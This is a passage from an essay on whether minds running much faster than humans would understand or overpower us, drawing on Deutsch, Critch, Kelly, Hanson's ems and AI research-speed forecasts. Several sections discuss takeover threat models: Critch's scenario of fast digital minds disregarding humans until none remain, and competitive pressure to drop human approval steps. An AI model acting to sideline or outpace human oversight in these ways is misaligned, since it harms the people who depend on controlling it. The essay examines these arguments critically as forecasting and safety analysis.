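Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, used the theory of computation to reach a similar view. A Turing machine, which has unlimited tape, can check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length, while a machine with a small fixed memory fails once the nesting is too deep for it to track. But above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other and they differ only in speed, so no machine is as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above those with fixed memory. For that reason, Aaronson had trouble believing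 that future AIs would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. A human thinking at 10,000 times our speed would be impressive, but we could still follow what happened by "playing it in extreme slow motion".

The poodles are a problem for this half of the argument because, with a tape, some training and enough time, they too can carry out any computation. By this standard they are as universal as people, so this ability can't be what separates people from dogs.

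The physicist David Deutsch thinks the difference between people and animals lies in software, because only people have a program for creating explanations. He thinks even an ape could run that program if somebody changed its brain neuron by neuron to install a human mind, much as Vinge imagined rewiring a dog's. The ape's smaller memory might not matter much, since people use only a little of what they know at any moment. Deutsch added that the project would be highly immoral because it would create a person in a deficient brain.

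The part about ideas is a response to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that some things are beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond an ape. Some alien brain might have special structures for concepts that ours can't hold. Deutsch replied that a special structure is still only a computer. If a person lacked whatever part of the brain makes love possible, an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would allow them to feel love.

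The device shows that a person could become something that has the missing ability, but so could the ape. To show that we differ from apes, Deutsch needs the further claim that people as they are can follow any explanation, or can at least understand what they lack and work out how to add it. The evidence for that is encouraging, since thousands of students learn quantum mechanics every year even though nothing in human evolution prepared anyone for it. But it isn't conclusive, because we wouldn't have noticed if there were an idea no human could have.

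### A cat opens a door

Patel argued in his essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* that Deutsch's hypothesis is incorrect. He thought animals might show that creativity can have limits, and in the interview he described a cat that wants to get through a closed door. It climbs onto a counter and jumps on the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. The cat seems to have had a theory and tested it. If so, it has some creativity, but not enough for physics, and humans could also have a limit, though a higher one.

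Deutsch replied that animals often do things they have never done before without creating anything. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a pattern of trees it has never seen and finds a way round them. Its genes contain the knowledge for this, as a very sophisticated program that turns what it sees into useful behaviour, and another wolf in the same situation would do the same. The cat's program for jumping onto branches might also work on handles. People round a campfire can tell a story about a wolf that almost ate them. No wolf can do this, although it takes much less sophisticated programming than the chase.

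The story illustrates well something that animals lack. It is harder to say whether they lack it completely. The evidence from the chimpanzees at Chimfunshi is inconclusive, because none of them invented the drawer trick but many learned it from a trained companion. Even if Patel is right about cats, a human mind at k = 1,000 would have whatever limits ours has and reach them sooner.

### How long is "in principle"?

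Deutsch's argument is about what minds could do with enough time, and for some problems there isn't enough. His own example was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a number of cities. For 25 cities, the number of possible routes is

24! ÷ 2 ≈ 3 × 10²³

A computer that checked a billion routes a second would take nearly ten million years to check every round trip through 25 cities. For 30 cities it would take about 140 trillion years, or ten thousand times the age of the universe.

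Speed helps little here. A computer a million times faster, working for the same ten million years, could check every route through 29 cities instead of 25. Better methods help far more. By 2006, mathematicians had found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists, using computers that were slow by today's standards. So on a problem like this, a slow mind with the right idea could easily beat a fast one that only knew how to check every route.

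"In principle" also obscures how much harder it is to find an explanation than to follow one. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. A good student can learn to follow the proof in a few years. If a fast mind spent a subjective century on a theory and was willing to write it up, an ordinary person might need only a long course of study to understand it.

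Slow people would struggle to keep up, because the fast mind wouldn't stop there. At k = 1,000 it could produce ten such centuries of work every year, and nobody could take all the courses. Aaronson's slow-motion replay would fall further behind the longer it ran. We could still understand any given part of what the fast mind had done, but not all of it, which is roughly the position each of us is already in with the rest of human knowledge.

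### Knowing what to try

Another objection is that choosing a procedure takes a skill that speed can't supply. Finney had argued on the same list in 1996 that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. He proposed testing this by giving an ordinary person hard problems from the Mensa tests and unlimited time. Sullivan (1997), another participant in the poodle discussion, disagreed. He wrote that a dog won't discover general relativity because its hardware limits it, but a normal human, or one not very far above average, might. He thought schools held most people back, and said he had learned calculus unusually early because his parents fought for it.

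Psychologists run something like Finney's test. They often give Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning with patterns, without a time limit, and people's scores still differ widely. So speed isn't the only thing that separates people on such problems. But an untimed test still takes only an afternoon, and someone with a thousand years and a library could learn new ways of approaching problems.

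Patel cited a survey of adult literacy in which, by his figures, 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't do things like total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could create the theory of quantum computing if they wanted to. Deutsch said the proportion was too large for hardware to be the cause. He thought that, apart from those with serious brain damage, they lacked knowledge and a culture that would make them want it. He gave the example of relatives who had to emigrate and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn.

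Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. Their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as between scores when people take the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that twins may share some feature, perhaps in their appearance, that leads parents to treat them alike without knowing it. Patel found it strange that researchers could have missed a feature that parents respond to so reliably.

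Patel has the better argument in that exchange, because the twins count against Deutsch's view that ordinary differences in intelligence are nearly all software. But the twins are compatible with universality. Deutsch allows brains to differ in speed and memory, and genes could affect both. A person who is slow at puzzles might still be able to learn anything, given more time than almost anyone would spend.

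In any case, this objection gives little support to premise 2. The fast mind has no better judgement about what to try than the person it was copied from. A copy of you running at k = 1,000 could discover general relativity in one year only if you could have discovered it in a thousand. The copy would then get there first, but with a theory that you were capable of finding.

### Getting the hardware

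Deutsch's suggestion that people could speed themselves up is the most practically important part of his argument and the least certain. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of a human brain so easily. A faster computer does your sums sooner, but you still read the answer and decide what to do at your usual pace. To think as fast as the machine, you would need to become software or connect much of your thinking to it, and the existence of one fast mind wouldn't guarantee a way to do either. An AI not copied from a brain might run very fast on hardware that no human mind could yet use.

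A delay in getting the upgrade would put you at a disadvantage. At k = 1,000, somebody who got it two weeks before you would be 38 subjective years ahead by the time yours arrived. You would then run at the same speed, but you'd have to deal with what they had done in those years. They might own the factory that makes the hardware, and you might not be able to afford the hardware.

Deutsch's point still holds as a claim about what people are. It would be wrong to call slow humans a lower sort of creature if the only difference is a machine they haven't been able to buy. But being able to catch up in principle doesn't protect them while they are still without the machine.

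### Goldfish

Vinge and Hanson disagreed about how well ordinary people could understand a strongly superhuman mind, which is a harder case than a fast human. Vinge compared people trying to understand such a mind to goldfish trying to understand us. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), a collection of comments on Vinge's ideas, Hanson wrote that he thought the comparison failed because goldfish apparently can't understand anything abstract. He thought a creature that can think at the human level could understand higher levels of thought in a general way, though perhaps slowly.

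Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still had the intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he increasingly found a view like Hanson's plausible. He was surest of a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. In a follow-up post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson wrote that he could hardly object to that claim.

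Vinge also noted that most of a human mind's activity is unconscious and that the self-aware part is probably small. He suggested that a superhuman mind might be similar, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's and a vast amount of unconscious work. It would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

We could talk to a mind like that, though it might not be able to explain its best ideas, much as people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. Our relationship with it would be more like that with a brilliant but inarticulate colleague than like that between a pet and its owner. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, a mind could be far superior to ours without a gap in understanding as large as the one between us and chimpanzees.

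### If Deutsch is right

If universality holds, premise 2 fails in one of its two senses. A faster mind would understand more than we do at any given moment, but nothing we couldn't understand with time and help. For a fast copy of an ordinary person, this conclusion barely depends on Deutsch's argument, because the copy starts with the same abilities as the original, and anything it learns in its extra centuries is something a human mind can learn. If there are better minds than ours, as Vinge expected, their advantage would have to come from something besides speed.

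Minds that differ from ours only in speed could not honestly justify their treatment of us by saying that we can't take on duties, as the New York appeals court said of chimpanzees. They could say that talking to us takes too long, but that is a complaint about inconvenience.

Premise 2 may still be true in the other sense, that of getting more done and winning when interests conflict. Suppose you play chess against a copy of yourself at k = 1,000, with three minutes for each move. The copy gets fifty subjective hours per move, and can spend some of them studying your earlier games. You would probably keep losing, even though neither of you is a higher kind of player and you could understand exactly where you went wrong when you went through each game together afterwards.

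## The slow-motion video: how much power does speed give?

The other half of premise 2 is that a fast mind would have as much power over us as we have over chimpanzees. That depends on how often quick thinking leads to quick results. A chess player who thinks faster can use all of that advantage, because there is nothing to do between moves except think. Most other things people compete over also involve building, travelling, testing and persuading.

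The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that speed alone should worry us. Critch had spent about twelve years telling people that AI could wipe out humanity, and they often asked for a story of how it might happen. When they heard one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular story and stopped worrying. So Critch began opening with a more general point, that people are extremely slow. Transistors can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells, so digital minds might eventually run ten million times faster than ours, and we would look as still to them as plants or rocks.

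At this point Critch would stop talking and play a slow-motion video of people on a station platform. It looks almost like a photograph, but one man's hand moves 45 seconds in. Critch then asked the listener to imagine a year in which AI systems worldwide decided and acted at ten million times our speed, which would give them ten million subjective years. Human civilisation shows little regard for plants or insects, and Critch thought a digital civilisation could develop with as little regard for humans, until none were left.

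Critch tried this on about 30 people and showed the video to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison with plants. Those who watched the video seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong.

This is some evidence that the video holds people's attention, but not that the argument is sound, since a striking film can also make people think hard about a false claim. Critch was also judging the effect of Critch's own chosen method, and had invited people to think about how things might go wrong, so it isn't surprising that they did. They might have been just as inventive if asked what a fast mind would have to wait for.

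### A dozen seconds at Grand Central

The video comes from *Stainless*, a series by the photographer Adam Magyar, who filmed waiting passengers from trains pulling into stations. Critch said it slowed people down about 100 times. One reader estimated 26 times, because Magyar filmed at 1,300 frames a second and the video seemed to play at 50. The reader also noticed that the train takes two minutes to stop in the video. The real train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds if the film were slowed 100 times, or in a more believable 4.6 seconds if it were slowed 26 times.

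Nautilus' *A Photographer Who Tinkers With Time* (2014) compares Magyar's frame rate with the 24 frames a second of ordinary cinema, which gives a slowdown of 54 times. That fits his full film of Grand Central in New York, which turns about a dozen seconds into almost 11 minutes. On either figure, the video would have to be hundreds of thousands of times slower to show what Critch described. At k = 10 million, those dozen seconds would last nearly four years.

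Several readers doubted that a whole mind could run that fast. The figure of ten million comes from dividing a chip's billion cycles a second by the roughly one hundred times a neuron can fire in a second, but a mind needs many cycles for each thought. One reader considered a speedup of 100 "totally plausible" and thought the argument still mostly worked at that speed.

Critch preferred this argument to saying that AI will treat us as we treat gorillas or ants, because it assumes less about how the AI's mind is built. The gorilla comparison works only if the AI's mind is superior to ours in roughly the way ours is superior to a gorilla's. The speed argument relies on transistors being faster than neurons, which is true whatever program they run. Assuming less is a real advantage, and it makes the argument a good fit for a mind that differs from ours only in speed.

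But the comparison with plants also assumes a motive. People clear a forest because they want the land or the timber, and thinking faster doesn't make a mind want either. One reader pointed out that there are much easier sources of carbon than human bodies, and wondered why a superintelligence would take no interest in the only species that had ever created one. Unlike plants, we can also reply, although at k = 10 million, a reply that takes you one second to give would take 116 subjective days to arrive for the faster mind.

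Magyar's purpose was almost the opposite of Critch's. He wanted to draw attention to "the unimportant, the ignored moments". Slowing people down made them more interesting to look at, at least over an 11-minute video, and the films spread online partly because of small details, such as the crease around somebody's mouth.

### Waiting for everything else

Critch had imagined AI systems *acting* ten million times faster as well as deciding, and this drew the most objections. A faster mind doesn't make a robot arm swing faster. Moving the same arm 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy, since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. The motor would also have to deliver that energy in a hundredth of the time, which takes a million times the power. Most existing machines would fall apart long before reaching that speed. Thinking faster also doesn't shorten experiments, and anyone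 whose help the fast mind needs will still answer at the usual speed.

A simple formula shows how much these delays matter. Suppose that thinking makes up a share p of the time a job takes, and that the rest of the work can't go any faster. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/k and everything else still takes 1 − p. So:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a ten-day job consists of nine days of thinking and one day of waiting for a delivery, p is 0.9. At k = 1,000, the thinking takes 13 minutes but the delivery still takes a day, so the whole job goes about 9.9 times faster.

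| Share of the work that is thinking (p) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

However large k gets, the speedup never exceeds 1 / (1 − p). The ten-day job would take almost the same time whether the mind is a thousand or ten million times faster than ours, although the faster mind would wait 27,000 subjective years for its delivery instead of just under three. So the huge number in Critch's argument matters less than it seems to. Once k is large, the speedup depends much more on how much of the work is thinking.

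### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection to predictions of a technological singularity. He imagined that an AI smarter than any human appeared one day in 2045, and he thought "not much" would happen the next day. Believers in the singularity expected much faster results. In one scenario he quoted, the AI would work out within hours how artificial proteins fold, and would have its first nanotechnology about two days later. One of their essays argued that even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them. Kelly called this reasoning "thinkism".

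In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) defines thinkism as the fallacy that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. His main example is ageing. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. Finding out requires more experiments on living things, and experimenters can't speed up a cell's metabolism. He also thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's best would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

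This is a good reply to Sam Harris's example of a machine that does 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. If the machine were studying human cells that divide about once a day, it would have plenty of time to think but would see them divide only about seven times that week.

A fast mind might simulate the cells instead. Kelly accepts that simulations can speed up science by picking out the most promising ideas, but he says they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Researchers then have to check, in ordinary time, whether the omission matters. A reader of Kelly's earlier essay replied that scientists already use detailed digital models of parts of the world, and that experimenting on a model *is* thinking. In the formula, a good enough model raises p by turning some of the waiting into thinking.

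Protein folding suggests that both of them have a point. Working out a protein's shape used to require slow laboratory work. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has now predicted more than 200 million shapes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. So computation replaced much of the waiting that had looked unavoidable. But AlphaFold was trained on shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and it doesn't provide everything a drug designer needs to know about a protein.

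If nine tenths of the work is thinking, a very fast mind still gets things done ten times faster than we do. So it doesn't follow that readers can relax, which is what Kelly told them at the end of his first essay.

### What a laboratory would do with the savings

The formula also assumes that people keep working the same way once part of the work takes almost no time. In practice they would move money and staff to the parts that are still slow. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), allows for this in a model of a laboratory with a fixed budget.

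About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than pay. Jones supposes that all the machines and materials in that third become infinitely productive, while people do their own tasks as before. If a laboratory didn't change its spending, its research would go 1.5 times faster, which is what the formula gives for p = 1/3. But it could now spend the machine budget on people, which would raise the speedup to 2.25 times. If AI could do only half of the work in that third, because the rest was for things like telescopes and buildings, the speedup would be 1.44 times.

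These results depend on how much a slow task holds up the others. Jones assumes it holds them up about as much as in Amdahl's law, and earlier estimates from hundreds of scientific fields suggest that this is roughly right for the typical field.

If machines were infinitely productive, research could go 4 times faster once they took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, and 225 times faster once they took over 90%. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, which are nearly all thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development or particle physics. A fast human-like mind could take over many of people's tasks, but it would need good robots for the ones that require hands.

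### Three companies

We can also estimate the value of speed by imagining that we lost some. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the AI forecasters Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) compare three imaginary companies, each trying to find better methods for building AI.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
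| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Talent | All like the median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies | All like the world's 100 best |
| Total computing power used | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each get through 50 years of work in one year. SlowCorp, included to test our intuitions, has less time, fewer people and less talent than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. They argue that if these disadvantages slow progress that much, having more time, people and talent should speed it up by a similar amount. They guess that AutomatedCorp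 would make progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because staff numbers and talent change too. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination, so the AI researchers' k would be below 17. Because AutomatedCorp also has 2,500 times as many working years as NormalCorp, and better researchers, a guess of 20 times the progress already allows for severe bottlenecks.

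Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why losing speed might hurt more than gaining it helps. People can barely get a project started in a week. Companies have also adapted to the balance of staff and computing power they have now. A wheat farmer who lost 99% of their water would lose most of the crop, but one with a hundred times the usual amount wouldn't grow much more.

They answer by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do but have computers like ours. The aliens could argue in the same way that researchers working at human speed wouldn't get much more done. If SlowCorp would do badly, the aliens would be wrong, and we might be making the same mistake about minds faster than ours.

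The alien example is a good answer to anyone who thinks extra speed stops being useful at exactly human speed, but it is less helpful for working out where speed does stop being useful. One commenter on *Slow corporations* suggested that the real limit might be the number of experiments a company can run on its largest models. Small models may not be capable enough to show whether a new method works, in which case a researcher could study them for fifty years without finding out.

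*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a wider range. It estimates that full automation of AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. (What AI has done for real programming teams is easier to measure, and comes up in the case of trading programs and AI agents.)

### A century in a decade

Even a tenfold speedup, rather than a ten-million-fold one, would be very hard to live with. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by squeezing the technological and political history of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother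 Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

But people wouldn't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the past century with the same inventions on the same dates, and everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think AI is more likely than not to bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate this would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort, partly because new ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative forecast for the ten years after AI matches human researchers is still a ten-million-fold increase. Most of that would come from more and better AI researchers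 rather than from faster ones.

They also give reasons why slow experiments might not delay everything. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged behind. With so much thinking available, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Researchers could also run more experiments at once, and later have robots do them.

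But some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model in which extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait. In this model, the ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times faster, before they allow for ideas getting harder to find, and they admit that their case "no longer seems clear". So their forecast depends a good deal on how much of science has to happen in order, which nobody has measured well.

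### Four days a year

Bottlenecks limit how soon a fast mind can get something done. To win a conflict, though, it only has to do better than its rival, which may face the same bottlenecks. Suppose two companies each have to run a six-month trial of a new product, and one of them is run by people at k = 100. Both wait six months, but the fast company has fifty subjective years to choose the best trial, prepare for every result and study what the other company is likely to do next.

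One of Critch's readers made this point with the computer game StarCraft, in which players gather resources and command armies. A faster player can't make the armies march faster than the game allows, but no human could beat a player with time to give each soldier the best possible order at every moment.

Another reader objected that being 100 times faster is useless without knowing what people are planning, and that people could meet in a room with no electronics. Somebody replied by imagining two rival firms, one with a very secure meeting room but only four days a year to make decisions, and the other with the whole year. Four days is about how much time an ordinary person would have each year against a rival at k = 100. The secure room would be useful, but most people would prefer the extra time.

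The same reader had argued that a fast AI would still need people to do things for it, and that they would slow it down. The reply was that this is more worrying than reassuring. If people slow an AI down, whoever manages without them gets ahead, so companies and governments will want to hand more of their decisions to machines. A country that required human approval at every step might then fall behind one that didn't.

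This kind of competition can't make cells divide faster, but it can remove some slow steps that rules impose. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days in advance, which MacAskill and Moorhouse mention as a possible reason for a delay in approving a Covid vaccine. At k = 1,000, fifteen days is 41 subjective years, so a fast mind would have a strong motive to get the rule changed. Such rules protect the slow only while slow people or their allies can enforce them.

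Where the rules do hold, a person can have a lot of power without spending much time on it. A company's shareholders typically meet only once a year, yet they can vote out the directors who run the company every day. But the directors write the report that shareholders read before the meeting, so they influence what the shareholders know when they vote.

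## Hanson's ems: an economy of people running at different speeds

In the economy Robin Hanson imagines in *The Age of Em* (2016), ordinary humans are much like shareholders. They own most of it at first, but faster people do the work and make nearly all the daily decisions. The book gives the most detailed picture there is of minds that are human in everything but speed. Hanson assumes that one new technology exists, then uses ordinary economics, with some physics and computer science, to work out what would follow.

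Copying a brain into software would take fast, cheap computers, scanners that record brains in fine detail, and models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson (2012) writes in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that with the resulting em, "you talk to it, it talks back to you", and that it may do a job for you if you give it enough reason to.

A firm could train one em and then make a million copies. Hanson expects firms to scan the most productive people they can find, so trillions of ems might descend from a few hundred humans. Once copies of about a thousand people were competing for jobs, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four or so of the cost of renting an em's hardware. Factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, and his working estimate is that the economy would double in a month.

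Hanson also assumes that brains are too complicated for anyone to usefully redesign an em's mind, apart from a few small tweaks, so ems still fall in love, gossip and argue. That makes the scenario a good but imperfect test of the argument about speed. He thinks typical ems would be about as exceptional as billionaires and Olympic gold medallists, so some of their advantage over the rest of us would come from being copies of unusual people.

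Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. That order of events looks unlikely now, because AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. The scenario can still be a useful thought experiment even if it is a poor forecast, and he presented it again in a 2026 talk in Puerto Rico, *The Age of EM*.

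### What speed costs

Brains use a huge number of cells that are slow by electronic standards, so Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each further increase in speed would cost more than the last.

An employer could therefore rent one em at k = 1,000 for an hour or a thousand ems at k = 1 for the same hour. Either way, the employer would get a thousand subjective hours of work for the same money. The fast em is the better choice only if it helps to have one mind do all the work in sequence. For this reason, Hanson thinks the speed of ems "should not much increase growth".

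Speed doesn't explain why human wages collapse either. In his 2012 talk, Hanson derived the collapse from cheap copying before he mentioned speed. Ems that thought no faster than we do, on equally cheap hardware, would put people out of work just as thoroughly.

Running an em also requires memory, and an em's memories take up the same space however slowly it runs. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how this sets a lower limit on speed. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. So:

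cost per clock hour = c × k + m

Here c is the cost of computing for one hour at human speed, and m is the cost of storing the mind for an hour. Suppose c is a dollar and m is a cent. Slowing an em from k = 1 to k = 0.1 cuts its hourly cost from $1.01 to 11 cents. Slowing it from 0.01 to 0.001 saves less than a cent, though the em again loses nine tenths of its subjective time. The slowest speed worth running is roughly k = m/c, where the two costs are equal.

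Hanson used estimates of how much computing and memory a brain uses to put this speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. Grace writes that at such rates "immortality looks a lot like dying". An em running at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have lived for about 17 months. If the em economy lasted a thousand years, that em would experience three seconds of it.

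Storage therefore costs almost nothing at human speed, and a slow life is cheap. An em running at k = 1,000 spends enough on hardware in one day to run at k = 1 for almost three years. Most ems who live long enough would need this cheap, slow life, because Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience. He told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that an em's useful career might last a subjective century, which at k = 1,000 is about five weeks of ordinary time.

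### Who would run fast

The first ems would run at about human speed. According to the book's chapter *Variations*, most would soon run within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave several reasons for choosing one speed over another. An em controlling a small, quick machine has to react quickly, while one steering a supertanker can be slow. Rivals racing to finish the same program would run as fast as they could afford. Resting fast would also make sense, since a worker who normally runs at human speed could take a day off at 1,000 times that speed and be back in under a minute and a half.

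Managers have a special reason to be fast. Hanson's example is a firm of 341 people in which every four people share a boss, every four bosses share another boss, and so on up to one person at the top. The top three levels contain 21 people, who spend much of their time in meetings trying to find out what the others know. One em at k = 21 could do all their jobs without needing those meetings.

That still doesn't explain why the other 320 should stay slow. At k = 16, sixteen workers and four front-line managers could do as much as 256 workers and 64 managers at k = 1. The firm would pay the same for computing and have fewer minds to store. Slower workers make more sense if the firm needs 256 different skills, or if the workers spend their days waiting for slow machines and customers.

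Bosses also negotiate, and a faster em can out-think the other side because it has more time to think. The more is at stake, the more it can gain from this. Since both sides know this, some of the money they spend on speed would do nothing for the economy as a whole, just as two litigants can each hire a more expensive lawyer without either gaining an advantage.

Most ems, however, would want to match the speed of the people they talk to. Hanson therefore expects speeds to cluster at a few standard values, each about eight times the one below. When ems from different clusters have to meet, the slower one can move to faster hardware for a while. (Whether the fast would slow down for someone they love is a question for the case of a fast person with slow friends.)

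Conversation also becomes awkward when signals take too long to arrive. Suppose a reply has to come within 0.1 subjective seconds. The signal must travel to the other em and back at no more than the speed of light, 300,000 km a second, so the greatest distance between them is:

distance = ½ × 300,000 km/s × 0.1 s ÷ k = 15,000 km ÷ k

| Speed (k) | Greatest distance | Clock time for a subjective year | Height of a matching body |
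|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 year | 1.7 m |
| 16 | 940 km | 23 days | 11 cm |
| 256 | 59 km | 34 hours | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 8.8 hours | 1.7 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 32 seconds | 0.0017 mm |

The last column applies to the roughly one-fifth of ems who would do physical work. Small limbs swing back and forth faster than large ones, so a smaller body would feel natural to a faster mind.

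An em in London talking to one in Oxford would notice a half-second pause before each reply at k = 1,000, and would wait nine minutes at k = 1,000,000. Fast ems would therefore crowd into city centres, where space is expensive. Ems who wanted to talk easily with everyone in a large city would have to stay fairly slow, and Hanson thinks typical speeds might even fall as cities grew. So competition wouldn't push everyone towards the highest speed the hardware allows.

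### Speed as rank

In his talk, Hanson summed up the social result as "Fast is basically high class, high status." Faster ems would tend to be richer and subjectively older. They would have the best locations, host the meetings and win the arguments. Their world would also feel calmer, since to an em at k = 1,000, an economy that doubles every month seems to double every 83 years. Subordinates might have to let the boss's software read their feelings, while the boss's feelings stayed hidden.

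Hanson applies ordinary social science to human minds that differ greatly in speed, and gets a class system. This sounds unpleasant, but more like a bad office than a zoo. The boss needs the subordinates' work, and they fully understand their instructions. If a subordinate moved to the boss's hardware, most of the difference between them would disappear.

Speed also doesn't always go with wealth. Most ems at k = 1,000 would earn little more than their hardware costs and might work twelve hours of every subjective day. Many would be short-lived copies, made by a firm for one task and deleted or retired a few hours later. A slow human with a decent pension fund would be much richer than these fast people and would have more free time in clock hours, though not in the number of thoughts that fit into it.

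### What ordinary humans would live on

Humans could not compete for jobs, because an employer could rent an em for less than a person needs for food and housing. They would have to live on what they already owned, such as land, buildings and shares. Hanson's advice for surviving in an em world is to "diversify your assets away from wages". (The case of trade with ants covers whether slow humans might still have something to sell.)

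If investments kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, a thousand dollars would become about four million in a year. Someone who invested the same amount six months later would end the year with a sixty-fourth as much, and someone with nothing to invest would still have nothing.

Most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so Hanson has proposed a kind of insurance against mass job loss, again on Overcoming Bias. He defines an event, for instance that the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. A fund then splits each of its assets, such as a share in a global index fund, into two certificates. One becomes the whole asset if the event happens by a certain date, and the other does if the event doesn't happen by then. Workers buy the certificate that pays off if the jobs disappear, and investors who think this is unlikely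 buy the other.

The certificates are cheap only while the event seems unlikely, so people have to buy them early. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. The payout would replace only one year's pay, although in a booming economy it might grow into enough to live on. Hanson says he has not persuaded any of the people who say they worry about AI to set up the scheme. Even if they did, it would do little for someone who couldn't spare the $300.

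### Why fast ems might respect property

All of this depends on ems letting humans keep what they own. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. You would want the inhabitants to obey laws that protect your property, and you wouldn't much care what else they wanted. He thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another post there, adds that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live with others who look, talk and act differently.

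Hanson's other comparison is with retired people today. Workers could kill them and take their savings, but doing so would threaten "the whole social infrastructure that everyone else relies on". In the book, he also mentions the social ties between workers and the retired.

An obvious difference is that workers today expect to grow old, while no em expects to become a biological human. Hanson admits this but points out that retired ems would be similarly vulnerable, because they would be slow, out of date and living on savings. Every em planning a long life would expect to join them, so a rule that let the fast rob the slow would threaten that em's own future within a few weeks of clock time.

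Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar case for artificial minds in general. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars. They have the votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. His historical example is Russia after the revolution, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and industrial output fell by about 80%. (The country was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for all of that.)

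In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans do useful work. If humans did none, AIs could agree to exclude everyone who produced nothing, and those who still had jobs would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs would also become obsolete one day and would still have their savings, so they wouldn't want a rule that allowed robbing those who were no longer useful.

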